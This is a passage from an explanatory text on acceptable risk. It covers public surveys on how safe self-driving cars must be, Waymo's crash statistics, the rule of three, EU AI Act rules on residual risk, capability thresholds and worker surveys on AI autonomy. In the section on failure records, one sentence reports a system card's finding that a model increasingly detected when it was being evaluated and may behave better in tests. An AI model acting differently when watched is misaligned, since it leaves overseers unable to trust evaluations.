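*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes a 2013 repeat of the study with 75 Americans recruited online, which kept the wording as close to the original as possible. Participants first rated either the risks or the benefits of all 30 items. The researchers then told them that the ideal risk is zero, but that an acceptable risk is "good enough", meaning that more safety would not be worth its cost. Participants judged whether each item was too risky, acceptable or safer than necessary. If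 they thought the risk should change, they said by what factor.

People who had rated risks gave motor vehicles an average risk rating of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times as safe. Dividing 50 by 7.9 gives an acceptable risk of 6.3 on the same scale. People who had rated benefits wanted motor vehicles to be 4.7 times as safe.

In 1978, participants judged that an item should be safer half the time. Participants in 2013 did so 25.8% of the time, and judged the current risk acceptable 66.4% of the time. Fox-Glassman and Weber think judgements changed mainly because many of the activities had become less dangerous. The samples also differed, since the original participants were more liberal and environmentally minded than most Americans.

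Both studies found that two qualities explain much of the risk people see in an activity. One is dread, which is high for risks that are likely to kill and could kill many people at once. The other is how unfamiliar the risk is, to science and to the people exposed. Self-driving cars are new, and their passengers can't control them, so these findings suggest that people will want them to be safer than ordinary cars.

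The individual numbers are much less dependable. In 2013 participants gave handguns the highest risk rating, 77, but thought the current risks of handguns and smoking were about right. They wanted skiing, which they rated 29, to be between 7 and 12 times as safe. Whether people choose the risk doesn't explain this, because participants considered smoking and skiing almost equally voluntary. Some of these answers are probably noise, since 75 people worked through 30 items in about 90 minutes. The original study also found that people accepted more risk from more beneficial activities, which partly supported Starr, but this pattern did not appear in 2013.

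### How safe a self-driving car must be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, developed a method that doesn't require anyone to name a factor. They surveyed 499 people in China, in these steps:

1. They randomly assigned 239 people to questions about human-driven cars and 260 to questions about self-driving cars. The second group also read a description of self-driving cars and imagined that these provided all daily transport.
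2. Everyone read statistics on road deaths and injuries, then considered a series of risks, such as one person in every 10,000 dying in a crash each year. The frequency of death ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million.
3. For each risk, participants chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two as acceptance.
4. They fitted a curve for each kind of car, showing how the share who accepted a risk fell as deaths became more frequent.
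5. They found the frequencies at which the same share accepted each kind of car, and divided the figure for human drivers by the figure for self-driving cars.

The curve is logarithmic:

A = m − k log₁₀ f

Here A is the percentage of people who accept the risk and f is the frequency of death. Each time deaths become ten times as frequent, acceptance falls by k percentage points. The constant m sets the height of the curve. Solving for f gives the frequency that a chosen percentage will accept:

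f = 10^((m − A)/k)

If the two curves have the same slope and acceptance of self-driving cars is d percentage points lower at every frequency, the ratio between the acceptable frequencies is 10^(d/k).

The result was that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. This ratio depends on how steeply acceptance falls as deaths rise, as well as on how people feel about self-driving cars. Suppose acceptance is 13 points lower for self-driving cars at the same death rate and falls by 20 points with each tenfold increase in deaths (both figures are invented). The ratio is then about 4.5. If acceptance fell by 40 points instead, the ratio would be only about 2.1. People who can't easily tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million give answers that change little with the numbers. This makes acceptance appear to fall less steeply, so the demand for safety looks larger.

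In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Averaged over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both. The table gives the frequencies of death that half the participants accepted.

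| Deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |
| Half accept this from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Half accept this from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

At this level of acceptance the ratios are nearly the same, 4.5 and 4.2, even though Korean participants accepted more than four times as many deaths from each kind of car as Chinese participants did. The method is therefore better for comparing two kinds of car than for finding a permissible number of deaths.

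"Four to five times as safe" is also easy to misread. It compares self-driving cars with the risk people say they would accept from human drivers, and real traffic is far more dangerous than that. If self-driving cars in South Korea were five times as safe as today's traffic, they would kill 17 people per million each year. Half the Korean participants accepted no more than 2.2 deaths per million, so going by these answers, most people would still reject the cars.

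Liu, Yang and Xu therefore proposed two criteria. A risk is tolerable if self-driving cars are four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. It is broadly acceptable if half of people accept it, which would require a risk about one hundredth of that of current traffic. By the figures in the table, this means self-driving cars would have to be nearly 40 times as safe as actual traffic in South Korea and 376 times as safe in China.

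### Stated limits and everyday risks

The table shows that even with human drivers, people travel at a higher risk than they say they would accept. The everyday risk in South Korea is 8.5 times the level that half of South Koreans said they would accept from human drivers, and in China the equivalent figure is about 90 times. The Americans who wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times as safe presumably also continued to drive.

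Liu, Wang and Vincent's explanation is that people tolerate the danger because they need the benefits of travel, which a question about deaths alone leaves out. This can't be the whole explanation, since Fox-Glassman and Weber reminded their participants that safety has a cost and still got a factor of five to eight. But they didn't specify the cost, and a person may want much safer cars in general and still vote against a lower speed limit.

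The answer options probably also contributed. "Hard to accept" counted as a refusal, although people may find a risk hard to accept and still take it, as a parent might on a dangerous road they drive every morning. The actual risk in China, about 1 in 5,300, was near the top of the range participants considered, so most of the options were safer than real traffic. Some people may therefore have taken a lower risk to be normal. This could have lowered the limits for both kinds of car, but it wouldn't explain the difference between them, because both groups considered the same range.

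Ignorance of the real figures is a less likely cause, because participants had just read them.

Anyone using the rule with R* will get very different results depending on the method. Starr's approach would allow self-driving cars in South Korea to kill 85 people per million each year, while the survey would allow 2.2. The risks people already live with show what they tolerate when the alternative is staying at home. Their survey answers may be closer to what they would want if they could have more safety without giving anything up. A more useful survey would offer realistic choices, such as waiting five more years for a car that is twice as safe.

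### Trust and feelings

People want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, perhaps partly because they trust the cars less and fear them more. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car. The students read that the driver or car was as safe as the average human driver. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the acceptability of the risk at 5.44 with the human driver and 4.71 with the self-driving car. They also trusted the self-driving car less (5.37 against 6.38) and felt more fear and dread (6.31 against 3.96).

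The difference in fear was the larger of the two, but a statistical analysis linked the lower acceptance to trust instead. A survey of 273 Korean students gave the same result. However, fear and dread mattered more than trust when the students rated how willing they were to take the ride. So someone can judge a risk acceptable and still be too frightened to get in. The researchers measured trust but didn't try to change it, so the analysis can't show that more trust would make people accept more risk.

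They then asked another 120 Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. Acceptance was 4.61, almost identical to the 4.62 for a human driver, although people still felt more fear. Liu, Wang and Vincent take this as support for the ratio of four to five. But they tested only one improved taxi, so the experiment couldn't show whether a taxi twice as safe would also have closed the gap. This group was also about three years younger on average than the students they were compared with.

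### Algorithm aversion and overrated driving

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) tested two psychological explanations for why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers, in three studies with a total of 4,566 Americans. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person. The other is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car slightly safer than the average driver seems less safe to them than their own driving.

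In the first study, 1,745 people used a slider to set the lowest level of safety at which they would take a ride, measured as the share of accidents avoided. Some answered about a self-driving car and others about a human driver from a ride-sharing company. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. At improvements of 75% and 90%, more people were willing to ride with a human driver than in an equally safe self-driving car.

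Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. An answer this high doesn't prove that most of them were wrong, because a few risky drivers can cause a large share of accidents. Suppose 90 drivers in 100 each have a crash risk of 1, and the other 10, who drink or speed, each have a risk of 11. The average risk is 2, so if everyone drove like the careful majority, half the accidents would disappear.

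The second study avoided this problem by asking 896 people how they ranked among American drivers. The median answer was the 76th percentile, and since only half of drivers can be above the 50th, many must have overrated themselves. People who ranked themselves higher demanded more from self-driving cars. The instructions were somewhat confusing, though, because the examples described a lower chance of dying in a crash, while people had to answer with a rank among drivers. Nineteen people would have ridden in a self-driving car that ranked with the worst 1% of drivers, but only one would have ridden with such a human driver.

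The third study tested whether people demand safer self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving. Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 people that most people overestimate their own abilities, with driving as one example. Those people then rated themselves at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't change significantly. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. People who rate their own driving highly therefore tend to demand more of self-driving cars, but their high opinion of their driving doesn't seem to be the main cause.

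### The cost of waiting

If these demands are biased, following them could kill people. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by Kalra and Groves at the RAND Corporation, who compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. A car that is 75% safer is four times as safe, which is close to what the public asks for. Kalra and Groves found that allowing the cars at 10%, rather than waiting for near-perfect safety, would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years. The cars would start preventing crashes sooner and would improve faster with experience on real roads.

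Some preferences about safety are hard to defend. In an experiment that Shariff and colleagues describe, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid a small chance that the vaccine would harm them.

But a strict demand can also be reasonable. In the example with 100 drivers, a self-driving car 10% safer than the average has a risk of 1.8, almost twice that of each of the 90 careful drivers. They would gain from meeting fewer drunk drivers, but the car would have to be twice as safe as the average to match their own driving. A careful driver can also slow down in heavy rain, while a passenger has to rely on the software.

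A safety margin also protects people against mistaken estimates. Participants in the trust experiments had to trust that the car was as safe as a human driver. If the real risk of a new system could be four times the manufacturer's estimate, it makes sense for people to ask that the estimate be a quarter of the risk they would accept. A software fault can also affect every car in a fleet on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes independently.

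Researchers could find out how much of the demand comes from such reasons by varying the facts a reasonable person would care about. They could tell some participants that an independent body had measured the car's death rate over billions of miles, and others that passengers could take over at any time. If participants then asked for a level of safety closer to what they accept from human drivers, most of the demand was probably caution. If they still wanted the car to be four or five times as safe, bias would be a better explanation.

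Even if the demand is entirely bias, a regulator can't ignore it. A car that is 10% safer saves few lives if only 11% of people will ride in it, and early crashes could make the rest more reluctant. Liu, Wang and Vincent warn that a lenient policy may backfire for this reason. They also admit that a strict policy would keep the cars from getting the road experience they need to become safe enough, and suggest that the parties may have to compromise.

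### Robotaxis and more recent opinion

About 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025 (Rafe and Das, 2026, *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*). If self-driving cars that were 10% safer than human drivers had done all the driving, about 3,700 fewer people would have died. About 33,000 people would still have died, each in a crash that people could blame on a machine.

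Rafe and Das investigated whether bad human driving makes people more favourable to AI drivers. They used a nationally representative 2024 survey of Americans, 49% of whom thought people in their area drove less safely than five years earlier. People who were more worried about local driving were slightly more likely to rate AI as the better driver. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and less enthusiastic people tended to rate AI driving lower. These two associations nearly cancelled out. Telling the public how dangerous human drivers are may therefore do little to make self-driving cars acceptable, although a single survey can't establish causation.

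Driverless services now operate on a large scale in several American cities, so researchers can also study what people do. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of passengers who were nervous at first, soon relaxed, and then perhaps trusted the car too much. Paid rides are better evidence than answers about a hypothetical taxi, but they have the weakness that Otway and Cohen found in Starr's data. People may choose a robotaxi because it is cheaper or arrives sooner, and the company's records leave out people who refuse to ride.

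Acceptance can also change quickly. In polls by the American Automobile Association that Shariff and colleagues cite, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles. A regulator who set R* from the first poll would have chosen a different limit than one who waited six months, although two or three crashes are weak evidence of how safe the technology is.

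### People who never chose the risk

Cyclists and other people near a robotaxi haven't consented to it the way passengers do by getting in. The trust experiments asked people to imagine being passengers, and ride numbers include only passengers, so neither measures whether the people outside the car accept the risk. Researchers need to ask them, though they may be more favourable than drivers, as Rafe and Das note from an earlier study of pedestrians and cyclists.

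An overall death rate can also hide a change in who dies. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 90 people in cars and 10 pedestrians each year, and the self-driving cars that replace them kill 5 people in cars and 15 pedestrians. Deaths have fallen from 100 to 20, so the cars are five times as safe and meet the survey's standard, but they kill 50% more pedestrians. If most of the people surveyed travel by car, a majority might accept this, but that wouldn't show that pedestrians ought to accept it.

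Taebi's distinction between acceptance and acceptability applies even if every participant is well informed and unbiased. A survey can show that half of people accept a risk, but it can't determine what the other half are owed. The researchers in the Korean survey based their limit on 50% acceptance. They could have chosen 80%, which would have given a much stricter limit, and no data could show which percentage was right.

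Acceptable risk also depends on the benefits. Someone who can't drive because of age or disability gains much more from a self-driving car than someone who enjoys driving, and may reasonably accept more risk. When one group benefits and another bears the risk, the first group's acceptance of that risk counts for little.

### Tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

Some regulators divide risks into bands instead of setting a single limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out the best-known version in a report on nuclear power stations. The top band contains risks that a regulator won't permit except in extraordinary circumstances. The bottom band contains broadly acceptable risks, which are so small that people generally don't worry about them. Risks between the two are tolerable, meaning that people put up with them for the benefits, on condition that the operator keeps reducing them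 as far as is reasonably practicable.

"Reasonably practicable" is stricter than the cost rule for reviews. The operator must keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a check on an AI agent costs $0.50 per action and prevents $0.40 of expected harm. Under the cost rule, the operator would drop the check, but under the stricter rule it would have to keep it, because $0.50 isn't grossly more than $0.40. If the check cost $20, the operator could drop it.

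Liu, Wang and Vincent adapted the bands to self-driving cars.

| Band | What the operator must do | Suggested level for self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Not operate, except in extraordinary circumstances | No safer than human drivers |
| Tolerable | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable | About four to five times as safe as human drivers |
| Broadly acceptable | Keep the risk low | Dozens to hundreds of times as safe as current traffic |

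The scheme doesn't make clear what to do with a car that is twice as safe as human drivers, and much of the disagreement is about such cars. Its inventors don't intend regulators to use it immediately, and they call the choice of an acceptable level a political matter.

Risk bands suit decisions about autonomy because they allow more than a yes or no. A regulator could forbid an AI system to act alone if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is tolerable, it could let the system act alone while the operator adds safeguards, and if the risk is broadly acceptable, it could ask for little more than monitoring.

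The regulator also has to decide whose risk to compare with the limit. Econlib's discussion of pollution describes an extreme choice, a "maximally exposed" person who lives within 200 metres of a plant for seventy years and stays outdoors nearly all the time. Critics consider this far too strict, because no such person exists. But an average over the whole population is too lenient, because a danger to a few people barely changes it. For self-driving cars, a sensible choice might be someone who really is exposed more than most, such as a courier who cycles in traffic all day.

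### Residual risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also relies on the idea of acceptable risk. The provider of a high-risk AI system must identify and reduce the system's risks, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also tell organisations that use the system about the remaining risk.

The Act doesn't specify how much residual risk is acceptable. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) object in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that this leaves a choice about values to companies and to the private bodies that write technical standards. Courts and legislatures normally decide when a public interest justifies limiting a fundamental right, but a provider who makes that decision weighs other people's rights against its own profits.

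A provider that follows the official European standards can presume that its system complies with the Act, so the people who write the standards have a lot of influence. Orwat and colleagues argue that standards bodies don't represent society, are easier for companies with more resources to take part in, and have little experience with fundamental rights. The standards may also cover only procedures, such as how to document a risk, and let each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could then follow the same standard and expose people to very different error rates.

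Science is less help in setting acceptable risks for AI than for chemicals or cars. Toxicologists can often find the dose at which a substance starts to do harm. Research can show why a hiring system rejects more women, but not how much discrimination is acceptable. Orwat and colleagues also argue that some rights don't allow any trade-off. Setting an acceptable error rate for a system that predicts reoffending means accepting in advance that some people will go to prison because of its mistakes.

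This last argument should not be applied only to machines, because human judges also make mistakes, and a society that keeps courts has accepted some of them. It would be better to compare the system's errors with those of the judges, and to compare the chances each gives people to challenge a decision.

The objection about who decides is stronger. Legislators can't set a number for every AI system, and Orwat and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold depends on the context. But public authorities could set limits for the most serious uses. The European Commission can already adopt its own specifications where it finds the standards insufficient. For other uses, the law could require providers to publish the error rate they accepted, why they accepted it, and whether they consulted the people those errors would affect.

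## Showing that a system stays within an accepted risk

A provider that publishes an acceptable error rate still has to show that its system meets that rate. Surveys and accident records can suggest a limit, but the limit restricts an AI system's autonomy only if someone can tell whether the system is within it. The most direct evidence is a long record of use without a failure.

### The rule of three

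Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it acts, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, we rule out any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

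p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a system stays within a limit of one failure in a million trials therefore requires about three million trials without a failure. The bound is the highest rate that the trials haven't ruled out, and the true rate may be far lower.

If the online shop found no database leak in 100,000 refunds, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At $5 million a leak, that would be an expected harm of $150 per refund. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if the test finds one failure and about 6.3/n if it finds two, so the shop would then need 4.7 million or 6.3 million trials to meet the same limit.

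### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

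Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer, because two similar rates are hard to tell apart. If the cars killed 20% fewer people per mile, researchers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, and 215 billion if the improvement were 5%. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

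The formulas for 11 billion and 215 billion miles rely on a bell curve. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this as inaccurate when crashes are few and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo has the largest published record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault.

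| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Luck could have affected a count of only three serious crashes, but the 95% upper bound is still only 7.8, or 13% of 58. If the comparison is fair, Waymo's cars are more than five times as safe as current traffic for serious crashes on these streets.

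Waymo chose the methods, but outside researchers have found a similar pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and excludes minor scrapes that a person wouldn't report to the police. It reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference in injuries, since there were also 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, and Waymo's airbags open in an empty car too.

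The result also depends on which human drivers the system is compared with. A report by Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire cars instead of all drivers, and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Andrew Miller rejects that finding in his newsletter *Changing Lanes*. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that a different benchmark can change the result a great deal.

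Waymo's record doesn't yet show an improvement in deaths, and the company acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* dates the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless car to 19 January 2025, in San Francisco. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, was thrown in front of another car and died. Two deaths in 271 million miles give an upper bound of about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the 2013 rate for all American traffic.

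In August 2026 a motorcyclist died in Dallas after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Someone could argue that this death shouldn't count against the software, which didn't cause the crash. Leaving out such deaths would improve the software's record, but a fair comparison would also have to leave out deaths that human drivers couldn't have prevented, and crash statistics rarely identify those.

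More driving will narrow the uncertainty. When Waymo gave 50,000 rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to match the average American driver. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, and its fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would still take almost seven years to drive the 1.4 billion death-free miles needed to show that the cars were five times as safe.

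Other fleets have made much less data public. Apollo Go, a Chinese service, had driven over 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but China publishes no crash data. In the United States, companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, but this method can't measure how often either crashes.

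### Why the calculation fails for AI agents

The rule of three suits driving unusually well because miles and deaths can both be counted reliably. General AI agents meet its assumptions less well, starting with the assumption that trials are independent. For example, the shop's agent might have handled three million refunds without a serious error. But if those refunds consist of about 3,000 kinds of claim, and the agent treats all claims of one kind alike, the record is closer to 3,000 trials than three million. The upper bound on the chance of a serious error with a new kind of claim is then about one in 1,000.

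Copies of the same software can also fail together. In April 2026 Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Two months later Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they might drive into construction zones (Daniel Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

The tasks in a test may also differ from those the system does in use. Waymo's benchmarks cover only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so 271 million miles of driving are little evidence of how safe the cars are on freeways. An agent's work varies far more than a car's. If a shop gives its refund agent access to the supplier accounts, the agent has a new task, and its record on refunds is weak evidence of how it will perform.

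Releasing a new version of a system also weakens the evidence collected on earlier ones. Bryan Reimer, a vehicle researcher at MIT, makes this criticism of Waymo's record in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo pools miles across software versions because each version alone has too few. A company that replaced its agent every two months and ignored the old version's record would need 50,000 clean trials a day to reach three million before the next replacement.

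There is no useful record for the worst harms. Nobody can let an agent try three million times to help make a biological weapon and count the successes, since one success would be a catastrophe. No such disaster has happened, but nobody knows how many opportunities there were, so a failure rate can't be calculated from that record either. A model may also behave better in tests than in use, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reported more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated.

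### Near misses

When serious failures are too rare to count, a company can count near misses. If one near miss in a hundred leads to a crash, a limit of one crash per million trips is equivalent to a limit of one near miss per 10,000 trips. Showing that a system meets that limit takes only 30,000 trips without a near miss.

Estimating crash risk from near misses assumes that the two have the same causes and that the ratio between them stays the same. An update that stopped a car from braking too late might remove most of its near misses without affecting the fault most likely to kill someone. The counts also depend on what people record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles of ordinary driving. But the first figure includes near misses and software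 anomalies that no human driver would report. It also divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

Near misses are more useful for warning of a problem than for estimating the risk. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a California freeway. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it. Waymo had already changed its software after similar incidents in May, so the new ones gave the regulator good evidence, even without a death rate, that the change hadn't worked.

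### Expert estimates

Experts can also estimate a risk that nobody has observed. In a structured exercise, the organiser breaks a disaster into steps, asks each expert for a range of probabilities for each step, and gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. If a disaster requires four steps, and each has a one in ten chance once the earlier steps have happened, its probability is one in 10,000.

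Such an estimate is only as good as its list of steps, and errors in the probabilities of those steps multiply. If experts set the probability of each of four steps too low by a factor of two, the disaster would seem 16 times less likely than it is. Experts' accuracy on questions with known answers may also be a poor predictor of how well they judge events that have never happened.

Evaluators can combine expert judgement with a system's operating record. A safety researcher's mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. The researcher's own group instead calculated how much driving adds to engineers' prior confidence in the car.

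For example, engineers might be 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million trials, with a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail once in 100,000. A flawed system would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without failing. If the system does get through them, the chance that it has the flaw falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The rule of three alone would show only that the failure rate was no higher than one in 100,000.

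But the engineers got this result by considering only two possible failure rates. A system that fails twice in a million trials would pass the same test 55% of the time, so passing does little to rule out that rate. Anyone relying on this method should check whether the conclusion still holds under a more pessimistic starting assumption.

### Granting autonomy in steps

Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain when self-driving cars reached the public. They recommended that regulators start with pilot studies, review the results on a schedule and change the requirements as evidence arrives. Waymo has expanded gradually, opening its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It began offering passengers freeway trips in November 2025. It paused freeway trips after the incidents in May 2026, then gradually brought them back from late July until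 California's ban in November. The service on surface streets continued.

The rule of three shows how large each increase in autonomy can safely be. After N clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/N, so the next N trials could be expected to contain as many as three failures. If the shop's agent has paid 1,000 refunds correctly, and the shop lets it pay another 1,000 of up to $50 each, three bad payments would cost at most $150, which the shop can afford.

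Extending a system's authority in steps works only if the early steps resemble the later ones. Fraudsters who ignored a system with a $20 limit may target it when the limit rises to $500. Failures must also be visible, tolerable and reversible, and someone must be able to withdraw the authority quickly. This approach doesn't help when a single failure could cause unacceptable harm.

### Capability thresholds

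For the largest harms, developers therefore mostly use capability thresholds. They test whether a model can do something that would make a disaster possible, and add safeguards if it can. One threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for instance, is whether a model can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon.

A developer can check whether a model is below a capability threshold without estimating how many people would try to use it to cause a disaster. But a low score is reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's full ability and the disaster requires that ability. Once a model passes the threshold, the risk depends on how well the safeguards work, which the capability test doesn't measure. Capability thresholds are also a poor guide to the risks of everyday autonomy, because a fairly weak agent with permission to delete a customer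 database can do serious damage.

The EU adopted a similar approach for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from such models. For each systemic risk it identifies, a developer that signs the chapter must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and may add estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The developer must then justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, allow a safety margin for faulty tests and safeguards, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

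The Code also asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may do this in words. They may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, except for four named risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code sets no maximum probability and leaves the developer to decide what is acceptable. Orwat and colleagues object to the same discretion in the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

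The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 didn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 did set numerical limits on its model's behavior. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty. By the rule of three, about 60 refusals in a row show with 95% confidence that a model answers fewer than one in 20 such queries. To turn that into a probability of harm, a regulator would also need to know how many people will ask, how often they will try again after a refusal, and what they could do with an answer.

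## Asking people which decisions they would hand to AI

People may want a human to make a decision even when an AI system would make it safely. An editor may enjoy choosing which stories to print, and a job applicant may feel that a person ought to read the application. Measures of risk don't capture these reasons, so researchers also ask people how much autonomy they would give an AI system. The answers depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

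### Whom to ask, and about what

The online shop could ask its employees about the refund agent. They know the work, but they may also fear for their jobs. It could also ask its customers, who lose money when the agent wrongly refuses a claim. The general public's opinion matters less for a shop than for a court or a welfare office, which acts for the public.

A question about whether AI should "handle customer service" covers too many decisions for the answer to be much use. A shop could act on the answer to a narrower question, such as whether its AI agent may refuse a $200 claim without an employee's approval. Most surveys ask about tasks, which are narrower than customer service as a whole but broader than a single decision.

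Surveys should also specify how capable the AI is. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes Friis and Riley's survey of 2,357 American adults about which occupations AI should take over. Allwork.Space's *Americans support AI taking 30% of jobs according to new study* (2026) reports that participants supported AI taking 30% of jobs, but 58% if it became more capable, faster and cheaper. If a survey doesn't specify the AI's ability, researchers can't distinguish people who think it isn't good enough yet from people who would object however good it was.

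Finally, researchers have to choose how people will answer. Ratings are easy to compare, but they let people ask for everything. A forced choice prevents this by making people give up one thing to get another. Free text lets people set their own conditions, but someone then has to interpret them.

### What workers want and what they think is needed

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) describes WORKBank, the largest survey of this kind. The Stanford database covers 1,500 American workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks. Workers described their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated tasks they had done themselves. Before rating each task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their job.

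In one question, Shao and colleagues asked workers to suppose that an AI system could do a whole task, and then to answer "how much do you want it to do it for you?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, which they count as a positive attitude to automation. Tax preparers gave a 5 to scheduling appointments with clients, while ticket agents gave a 1.5 to tracing lost baggage. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

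The 46.1% figure depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. A rating of 3 meant "moderately", and only about 6% of tasks had an average rating of 2 ("slightly") or less.

Another question used the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

- H1: The AI does the task alone.
- H2: The AI needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: The person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
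- H4: The AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: The AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

Workers placed each task on this scale by answering "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete it effectively. The answers measure how much collaboration workers think a task needs, which may differ from how much they want. A graphic designer might think an AI could produce a good layout alone but still want to design it personally.

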